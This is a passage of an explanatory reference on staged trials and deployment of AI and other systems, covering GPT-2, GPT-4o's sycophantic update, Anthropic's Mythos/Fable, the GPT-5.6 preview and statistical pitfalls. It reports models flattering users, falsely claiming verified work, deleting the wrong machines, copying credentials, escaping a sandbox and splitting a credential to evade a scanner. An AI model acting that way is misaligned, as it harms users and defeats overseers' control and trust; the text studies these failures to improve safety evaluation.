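Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited the capability of the published model but not how many people could use it. OpenAI's report on the project, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps between releases gave the lab time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

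Four research groups examined the full model before its release. Cornell studied disinformation, the University of Oregon looked for bias, the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect GPT-2's writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected some of GPT-2's articles, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

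The Middlebury researchers showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, after further training on suitable texts. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A less accurate one would produce mostly false alarms if few of the articles it checked were machine-written.

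OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using it for spam and phishing. This was weak reassurance, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see what they did with it. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

The project also had no proper stage gate. In August OpenAI had warned that malicious use or a partner's findings might change its plans, but it didn't specify what would be bad enough to do so. In November it took some comfort from credibility having risen only 0.19 points between the last two versions, but the rise from the 355-million-parameter version to the final one was 0.84 points. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can take many small steps that each look acceptable, and end up releasing a model it would have refused to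 release in one go.

Holding GPT-2 back for longer might have achieved little. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and by November other organisations had published larger ones.

### Iterative deployment

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering newer models through an API, which lets customers use a model while it stays on the company's servers. This allowed OpenAI to monitor how people used its models and cut off abusers. After about two years, OpenAI concluded that misuse often differed from what it had feared most, and that it had learned far more about safety from deployment than it could have from research alone.

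OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes AI development as a series of increasingly useful systems rather than a sudden leap. On that view, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes two further aims, to "give society time to adapt to changes" and to let people enjoy the benefits.

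The same OpenAI document attributes the company's handling of GPT-2 to an older view that called for "outsized caution" about the systems of the day. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting "the history of GPT-2 in a concerning way". The record from 2019 partly supports him. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps, studied the results of each, and offered the process as a test case for developers of more powerful models. This approach is close to what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment.

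A common objection to iterative deployment is that it tests systems on the public, so some people are harmed before a failure is found and fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, takes this objection further. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. It also rejects the assumption, which it attributes to OpenAI, that the only meaningful evidence comes from building and deploying such systems.

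OpenAI's argument is strong for failures that are visible, limited and easy to reverse, since no laboratory test will find all of them, but it offers little help with failures that nobody could undo. Much therefore depends on whether progress is continuous. Experience with the current system is a useful guide to the next if each system fails in roughly the same ways as its predecessor, only somewhat worse, but a good record so far may be misleading if a new system can fail in an entirely new way.

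### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A much more ordinary failure showed how iterative deployment can go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people a week were using. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised virtually any idea. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

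OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates. The Decoder (2025) adds when the old version came back.

| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began to roll out the update |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout was complete |
| Saturday 26 April | Staff monitored early use and feedback |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff saw that the model was behaving badly, and late that night changed its standing instructions to limit the damage |
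| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the old version back and paying users were due to follow. OpenAI published a first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published the fuller account |

The problem began in training. To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, other systems score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data.

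Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on expected approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6. If it makes up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4. Two changes that each added 20 percentage points to the weight of approval, starting from zero, would both pass if OpenAI tested them one at a time, but together they would train the model to flatter.

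OpenAI then reviewed the combined model in several ways:

- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally gave good results. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.
- The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. A model that tells an honest user what they want to hear is a different problem.
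- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff chatted with the model. Some of them reported that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update because of a few subjective comments, despite good quantitative results. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

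The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI would probably never launch anything if any tester's vague doubt could stop a launch, but it could have investigated this one. A few days spent comparing both versions' replies to bad plans and false beliefs would probably have revealed the problem.

### Why approval rewards flattery

The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem. OpenAI compared the two versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which replies users preferred side by side, and by how much people used each version. Training had just used the same kind of ratings as a reward, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on the test.

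Suppose 1,000 users describe a bad business plan to the honest version and another 1,000 describe it to the flattering one. The honest version gets 600 thumbs up and the flattering version gets 800, so the test shows an improvement even though the flattering version gave worse advice. Testing 100,000 users in each group would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Users are unlikely to correct the error through their ratings, because those who ask don't already know that the plan is bad, and those who later lose money on it are unlikely to come back and change their rating.

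Random assignment is still useful here because it shows that the new version caused the difference in ratings. But the test lacked an outcome that flattery couldn't improve. For example, people who know the right answer could judge the replies, or users could report weeks later whether the advice had helped. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, though some people remain satisfied with bad advice.

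The rollout was also too quick to work as a trial. The update reached everyone within about a day, and OpenAI spent two days monitoring it only after that. If OpenAI had stopped at 1% of users, about five million people a week would have had the new version. That is more than enough to reveal such a common behaviour without exposing the other 99% to it.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability, even when the A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, promised to give more weight to what its testers noticed, and considered a new phase in which volunteers would try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected little change.

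These were sensible corrections, and OpenAI explained its mistake in unusual detail. But while OpenAI promised to weigh numbers against impressions, the people who want to launch still make the decision. OpenAI did not publish a level of sycophancy that would stop a future update.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

By 2026 developers were more worried about attacks on software. In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in programs. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model to look for weaknesses in important software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it also published a 244-page report on the model's abilities and safety,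 the first time it had done this without a commercial release.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that those companies might release them without safeguards. The limited release gave defenders time to repair their software first.

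That is a good reason for a limited release, but it differs from testing the model. The 10,000 flaws were in other people's programs, so they are not evidence of how Mythos itself might go wrong. The partners also could not test the safeguards a public version would need. *Project Glasswing*, hugobowne's unofficial guide to Anthropic's report, explains that automatic monitors looked for misuse by partners but did not block their requests. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release.

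Within ten days Anthropic had released a model called Fable 5 to everyone. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 went only to Anthropic's partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Before the launch, the US and British governments, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

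On 12 June, days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a program and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed only a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find.

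If that description is right, the jailbreak was poor grounds for withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were inevitable. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders have only the company's account. An agreed rule would have helped both sides. It might have required withdrawal for a universal jailbreak, but only a quick repair and closer monitoring for a narrow one.

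The government restored both models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic has kept the two levels of access since then. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, and everyone else gets Fable. Restricted access, which began as a step before general release, is now a lasting arrangement for the most dangerous abilities.

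### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

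OpenAI's preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which companies were taking part, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not under such severe restrictions. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users and from people defending against attacks, and should not become the normal way to release a model. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the White House then cleared a wider launch after technical testing and talks with the company. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

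OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. The second question matters because defenders and attackers can both use a program that looks for security flaws.

Most of the failures that OpenAI published had come to light before the preview, when its own staff used the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes three involving Sol, the most capable version:

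- A user allowed it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and deleted files. It later admitted that some unsaved work might be lost.
- It wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not.
- When a job could not read its files, it searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.

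OpenAI also used simulated deployment, described at the start of this reference, to predict how Sol would behave. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it predicted that Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data or getting around security controls. Monitoring of real internal use showed a similar increase. The overall rates remained low, but the chat results alone would have made Sol look better behaved than GPT-5.5. Some models can also tell a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

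When OpenAI released the models to everyone, it made the safeguards against cyberattacks stricter than before. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users whose harmless requests were blocked could easily try again with a less capable model. OpenAI presented this as iterative deployment, because it could start cautiously and relax the safeguards later.

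The card lists six points as the most important to know about GPT-5.6, and none of them is a failure that preview partners found. The partners may have reported problems that OpenAI quietly fixed, but the six points don't show whether the 13-day preview changed anything.

### Thirty days for the government

The government improvised in June because its planned system did not yet exist. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave officials 60 days to set it up. The order has two main parts.

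Officials must first develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related work. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Second, officials must design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the partners who get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", rather than to the public. According to Mondaq, an earlier plan had allowed 90 days. The order states that it does not authorise any requirement for a licence or approval before release.

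Critics with different politics doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that the order had really set up involuntary approval, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Events mostly support these critics, although the order's wording does not. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product can't easily refuse a request for access. However, the government's action against Anthropic relied on export control powers that it had before the order.

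The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

It makes sense to keep some of the tests secret, since a published test of hacking skills could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the government could publish the consequences of a bad result without revealing the questions. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether there is a stage gate. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so they would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery during the 30 days.

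### Partners and the public

The first users in the 2026 releases also differed from later users. Mythos Preview went to organisations that maintain important software, employ security experts and want to fix flaws. They had signed up under their own names and knew that Anthropic was monitoring them, so even millions of uses by such partners would reveal little about misuse by the public.

The GPT-5.6 preview also left out ChatGPT users, who had to wait while about 20 companies used the models through the API and a coding tool. Such a preview can find problems with software projects, but it will probably miss how a model affects someone who is lonely, ill or convinced of a false belief. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

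Developers partly fill the gap by paying experts to attack a model before release. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and also hired outside testers. This is much better than waiting for criminals to find them. But Fable's testers had also worked for thousands of hours, and someone still reported a new jailbreak within days of the launch, because far more people were then trying to find one.

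### Weights that nobody can take back

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic could switch off Fable in an evening, because both models ran on computers the companies controlled. A company can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published, because anyone who has copied them can keep using the model, share it, and train it further. The Middlebury researchers showed that further training could make GPT-2, a general model, produce propaganda, and the same method can remove a model's safeguards.

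If a hosted model goes wrong at the third stage of a release, its developer can return to the second, but a developer that has published a model's weights can only decline to publish the next model. OpenAI published the last GPT-2 model partly because it had not seen misuse. For an irreversible step like this, it would have been better to require positive evidence that misuse would remain limited, though it's hard to see how anyone could have produced that evidence in 2019.

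There are serious arguments for publishing weights. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 partly so that researchers could learn to detect its output. Open models also let people study, adapt and run AI without depending on one company. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026) examines how open AI could serve poorer countries, but in its foreword, officials at the Asian Development Bank warn that requiring full openness of weights and training data could bring a risk of misuse.

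A developer that wants to publish weights can still run a staged trial first. It can offer the model through an API for some months, study how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are good enough. The developer would still learn little from the trial about what people will do once they can remove the safeguards, so it should also test the model without them.

### Failures inside the company

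A model can also cause harm while it is kept private. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. When OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, although OpenAI had confined it to a sandbox (here a sealed software environment, not a regulator's programme). Earlier models had given up, but this one searched for about an hour, found a weakness in the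 sandbox and posted its work publicly.

OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited the model's method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak was harmless and even useful, but if the model had posted something dangerous, nobody could have taken it back.

In another case, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together later, so that the whole credential never passed through the scanner. It openly described this as a way to get past the scanner. Each step might have looked acceptable by itself, so a monitor that checked one action at a time could have missed the plan.

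OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that follows an entire task and can interrupt it. OpenAI then tested the model again in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one of the missed actions, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

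This is one of the better examples of a staged trial working as its designers hoped. Few people had access, someone was watching, and the company stopped when things went wrong. There is less evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model misbehaved before or after the repair, and it tested the new safeguards on situations like those that had prompted them, much as Amsterdam seems to have checked its bias correction on old applications.

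The company also ran the whole trial itself and chose when to tell the public. The executive order would not necessarily have changed that, because its 30-day period applies only before a release to partners.

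## Which failures the trials caught and which they missed

OpenAI caught a long-running model getting around security controls during internal use, but the company's earlier A/B test of GPT-4o missed that the new version flattered users. The table compares these two trials with the others.

| Trial and stage | Exposure | Outcome measured | Failures caught | Failures missed | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
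| TGN1412, phase 1 | 6 men given the drug | Side effects | Cytokine storm | None known | Organisers, regulator |
| Rofecoxib, APPROVe trial | 2,586 patients, some on placebo | Bowel polyps; heart attacks, strokes and other clots | Higher risk of clots | Whether short courses were safe | Merck, advised by a safety board |
| Doctronic in Utah, phase 1 | First 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per drug group | Physicians' agreement with the AI | Needless escalations, missing test results | A risky heart drug on the list, which members of state boards questioned | The state |
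| AI Consult in Kenya, first comparison | 20,589 visits with the tool | Errors in notes, unresolved warnings | Slow replies, ignored warnings | Any modest effect on patients' health | Penda |
| Smart Check in Amsterdam, live pilot | Nearly 1,600 applications | Wrongful flags by group, accuracy | Too many flags, reversed bias | Worse bias against full-time parents, which journalists found | The city |
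| Face recognition in London, ten deployments | Everyone who passed the cameras | Accuracy of matches | Wrong matches, outdated watchlists | Whether the cameras beat ordinary policing | The Met |
| Cruise, paid service | Passengers and other road users | Crashes, as Cruise reported them | Wrong response after a collision | Cruise's incomplete reporting, at first | State regulators |
| Waymo, public service | 271.3 million driverless miles | Crashes, compared with human drivers | Passing school buses, entering closed freeway lanes | Overload of remote staff, until a power cut | State regulators |
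| GPT-4o update, A/B test | A small number of users | Ratings, preferences, amount of use | None published | Flattery | OpenAI |
| Fable 5, expert attacks before release | No public users | Universal jailbreaks | None found | A reported jailbreak, days after launch | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's long-running model, internal use | Some staff | Actions during long tasks | Escape from a sandbox, a disguised credential | None published | OpenAI |

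Most of the failures that the trials caught were frequent, quick to appear, and visible to someone checking for them, and staged trials detect such failures reliably. In London, an identity check exposed a wrong match within minutes. In Nairobi, anyone sitting beside a clinician could see that the replies were slow.

The Cruise collision is an exception because, although rare, it was severe enough for one case to expose the fault. But severity only makes a failure easier to recognise once it has happened, so with a slightly smaller fleet or a luckier month, the fault would have stayed in the software.

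The APPROVe trial caught rofecoxib's harm even though the harm was slow and looked like ordinary illness. Trials can therefore find slow, hidden harms if they last long enough and have a control group, but such trials are expensive.

GPT-4o's flattery is the most troubling exception. It was common and appeared immediately, but the A/B test measured only outcomes that flattery could improve. Penda might have made a similar mistake without its shadow-mode group. Of the four conditions, using a measure that would reveal the failure seems to matter most.

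The table probably makes trials look better than they are, since it can list only failures that somebody eventually found. Undiscovered failures are more likely to be slow, thinly spread or hard to trace to the system.

### Petrol prices in Germany

A small trial cannot detect harms that appear only at scale, and pricing software at German petrol stations seems to have caused such a harm.

The software uses machine learning to set prices and became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied its effect on margins, the pump price before tax minus the wholesale price. German stations must report every price change to a public authority within a minute, which gave the researchers data on 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018.

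The economists could not see which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. Stations that shifted went from about six price changes a day to nine, for example. If at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks of each other, the economists counted the station as an adopter. They found 3,323 adopters, more than half of which had switched in the spring or summer of 2017.

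Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software just when it gets a better manager, who would have raised margins anyway. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, which makes adoption more likely but should not otherwise affect the station's margins. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted the software. Headquarters may subsidise the software or train staff to use it, but a new manager at one station is unlikely to prompt that support.

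In markets (postcode areas) with two stations, margins did not change significantly when only one station adopted the software. When both did, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%. Average margins did not change significantly at stations with no local competitor. If the software had merely become better at predicting demand, margins at those stations should have risen too, so it more likely raised margins by weakening competition.

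Most of the increase came more than a year after both stations had adopted. By then each was much more likely to match the other's price cuts within five minutes, and the more expensive station had almost stopped undercutting the cheaper one. A price cut wins few customers if the rival copies it immediately, and the software may have learned this from experience. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the economists, point out that most countries' competition laws would not forbid this, because each company adopts the software on its own, without any agreement.

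### How strong the evidence is

The size of the effect is uncertain. Only about 100 two-station markets had two adopters, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents. The estimate also changed between versions of the study. A 2020 version put the increase at 28%. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats that result as strong evidence of collusion, while *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rates it only "weak positive". The final version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), keeps the central finding and extends it to three-station markets, where margins rose only if all three stations adopted.

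Some stations are probably misclassified. A station that only reacted faster to an automated rival could look like an adopter, although the economists found 390 two-station markets with only one adopter, which suggests this was not common. The instrument could also fail if a brand promoted the software and changed its pricing policy at the same time, because the method would attribute the effects of both to the software.

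Higher margins also don't prove that the software learned to collude. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows in theory that fast automated pricing can raise prices without the usual tactics of a cartel. In their model, one company's faster software alone can raise everyone's prices. The German data show no sign of this effect, but the model also predicts high prices when every company automates, and that case is harder to distinguish from learned collusion.

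Simulations have not settled this question either. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) repeated a well-known experiment and confirmed that learning algorithms can reach prices above the competitive level without being told to. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a dispute over whether such results reflect real coordination or algorithms that stopped experimenting too early. Drivers pay higher prices in both cases, but the distinction matters to a court.

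### Why one company's trial would miss it

Suppose a chain had tried the software at one station in each of 100 two-station towns and compared them with 100 similar towns. After two years, it would probably have found no harm to drivers. That result would be correct for towns with one adopter, and adding more of the chain's own stations would not change it, because the rival in each town would still be setting prices by hand. The chain would also have had little reason to look for harm, because it would have been measuring profit and would have counted higher margins as a success.

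A small random pilot covering every chain would do little better. If 5% of stations had the software, both stations would have it in only 0.25% of two-station markets (0.05 × 0.05). Germany had 1,307 such markets, so that would be about three. If 20% of stations had it, there would be about 52. The same arithmetic applies to any harm that requires two users to meet, so a random pilot at 5% of full scale would produce only about 0.25% of the cases.

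Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that respond to a rival's price cut in a way that keeps prices high. A simulation can test two algorithms against each other from the first day. But regulators have to guess which rivals the software will face, and software that behaves well when installed may learn to keep prices high over the following year.

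### Varying the share of people who get the system

Trial organisers can look for harms of this kind by giving the system to a different share of people in each area. Liu and Shaikh (2026) describe this method in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*. The organisers first assign each area a share at random, then randomly choose that share of its people to receive the system.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to test a French programme in which private agencies gave unemployed young graduates intensive help finding work. The economists randomly assigned each of 235 local job markets a share of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and chose that share of its eligible job seekers for the programme. Nearly 30,000 people took part in the study.

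According to *Job Placement and Displacement*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network several of the economists belong to, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work after eight months than people in the same areas who were not. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported that difference as the programme's benefit. But the people not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have such work than job seekers in areas with no programme. Compared with job seekers in those areas, the people offered help gained only about 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

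Much of the apparent benefit therefore seems to have come from moving jobs from one group of graduates to another. In the most competitive job markets, the people left out did 7.7 points worse than those in untouched areas. After a year, even the advantage over neighbours had disappeared.

But the evidence for displacement is not strong. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level, and Crépon and colleagues could not show that the loss grew with the share of people offered help, perhaps because the experiment was too small. J-PAL's *Job Placement and Displacement* (2011), a note on preliminary results, had reported no displacement. Only about a third of the people offered help enrolled, which would make any effect on others harder to detect.

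The same design would suit an AI tool that writes job applications, since one applicant's advantage may be another's loss. A regulator could assign pricing software to neither, one or both stations in randomly chosen towns and follow them for two years. The method also fits a staged trial because, according to *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020), researchers can run such experiments in sequence to see how the effects on others develop. One of Liu and Shaikh's tests checks whether the effect on any untreated person exceeds a preset limit, and organisers could use that limit to decide whether to move to the next stage.

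To learn what happens when everyone has a system, the organisers must give it to everyone in some areas. Whole towns might then pay more for petrol, a harm that a small pilot would have avoided. The areas must also be fairly separate, because if a tool changes a national job market or the whole internet, no unaffected area remains for comparison.

### Ten thousand uses at ten sites

Trials of this kind need many areas, because people in one area share its employers, prices and habits. The same problem affects any trial that gets most of its uses from a few places. If staff at one hospital ignore the system's warnings, a thousand uses there can all go wrong for the same reason.

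The formula for cluster trials in the section on drug trials shows how much information this costs. Its result, called the design effect, is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of uses at each site. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines ρ as the share of all variation in an outcome that comes from differences between sites. Suppose a trial records 10,000 uses, 1,000 at each of ten sites, and ρ is 0.05:

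1 + (999 × 0.05) ≈ 51

10,000 ÷ 51 ≈ 196

For estimating an average, the 10,000 uses give about as much information as 196 independent ones. If none of the 10,000 fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.03% when applied to the raw count, but below about 1.5%, fifty times higher, when applied to 196 uses. The adjustment is rough because the formula that gives 196 is meant for averages, not for the chance of seeing a rare event, but it shows that the raw count can make the bound much too low.

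Increasing the number of uses to 100,000 at the same ten sites raises the effective number only from 196 to just under 200, and it can never pass 200 (the number of sites divided by ρ). Spreading the original 10,000 uses over 100 sites would raise it to about 1,680.

A correlation of 0.05 is plausible but fairly high for medical outcomes. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* found a median of 0.01 across 17 studies. It also cites another review with a median of 0.045 and values as high as 0.28. With a correlation of 0.01, the ten sites would provide as much information as about 910 independent uses.

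Even this adjustment may be too small for AI systems. The formula treats the sites as independent, but all ten may run the same model, in which case a bad update would reach them all on the same day.

### Slow harms

Organisers can look for slow harms without delaying a useful system for years if they keep following the trial's users after general release and maintain a comparison group. A software company could leave a randomly chosen 1% of users on the old version for a year or two, if that is safe. A hospital worried about doctors losing their skills could ask them to read a few scans each month without the tool and track their accuracy.

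Longer follow-up has its own problems. People drop out or can't be reached, as Penda found after only eight days. People in the comparison group may start using a similar product elsewhere. By the time the results are ready, the model may be out of date.

Incident reporting costs much less than a trial and can continue for as long as the product is in use. It relies on people noticing a harm and suspecting the system, so it is poor at detecting harms like the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib or a price increase of four cents per litre of fuel.

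Post-market surveillance can fill part of that gap by searching routine records for patterns that no individual would notice. Germany began collecting fuel prices in 2013, partly because of concerns about tacit collusion, and economists later found such a pattern in those records. But the first results came out about three years after the pricing software had spread, and the economists had to guess which stations used it because the records did not show this. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software at petrol stations, which would let regulators compare prices directly and see whether competitors were using the same product.

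Surveillance still requires someone to choose what to search for, and for rofecoxib that choice was easy only in hindsight. If everyone adopts a system at about the same time, even complete records may not include a comparison group.

### Adversaries who adapt

The detection formula assumes that a failure occurs at a steady rate, but attackers look for inputs that cause one. Honest users may almost never send a message that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, so a trial will probably miss the weakness. Once an attacker finds wording that works, nearly every message they send may succeed, and they can share the wording with others.

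Adversarial testing is the usual supplement to staged trials, because hired experts deliberately search for weaknesses. They can find problems in a week that honest users would not reveal in years. If they find nothing, that shows only that the system withstood those experts with the methods and time they had, as the jailbreak reported after Fable 5's launch illustrates. The result can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

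After release, developers can watch for suspicious use and pay outsiders who report weaknesses. Rewards attract honest researchers, but a criminal may earn more by keeping a method secret. Monitors can also miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps, as with the split credential at OpenAI, and they don't cover copies of a model whose weights are public.

Repairs also need adversarial testing, because attackers will study them. Before each new stage, a developer could tell its testers exactly how the latest safeguards work and pay them to find ways around those safeguards. Retesting only the attacks that worked last time shows whether the developer has blocked them, but it doesn't find the new ones that real attackers will look for.

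## Whether trial results hold in wider use

A trial can catch every failure among its own users and still be a poor guide to what happens when the system spreads. Four things can change between the trial and wider use:

- People: later users may bring harder cases than the trial's users did. In Amsterdam, Smart Check's bias reversed when the city moved from past applications to new ones.
- Sites: equipment, staffing and routines vary. Fosset and colleagues describe software that had matched specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease in a large study of existing data. In Thailand it rejected images or timed out, because the lighting was poor and the internet connection slow.
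- Operators: the developer's own engineers may run the trial, while later customers have to train staff and fix problems themselves.
- Versions: the developer may update the system during the trial or after it.

### Reweighting for different people

Differences between people are the easiest to correct, provided the trial included every kind of person who will use the system. Take a system that makes errors in 1% of simple cases and 5% of complex ones. If 90% of the cases in a trial are simple, the trial will show an error rate of 1.4%:

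(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 1.4%

In a population split evenly between simple and complex cases, the rate would be 3.0%:

(0.5 × 1%) + (0.5 × 5%) = 3.0%

The error rate has more than doubled, although the system is the same. If the organisers had recorded the two rates separately and known the new mix of cases, they could have calculated the 3.0% before expanding, a correction called reweighting.

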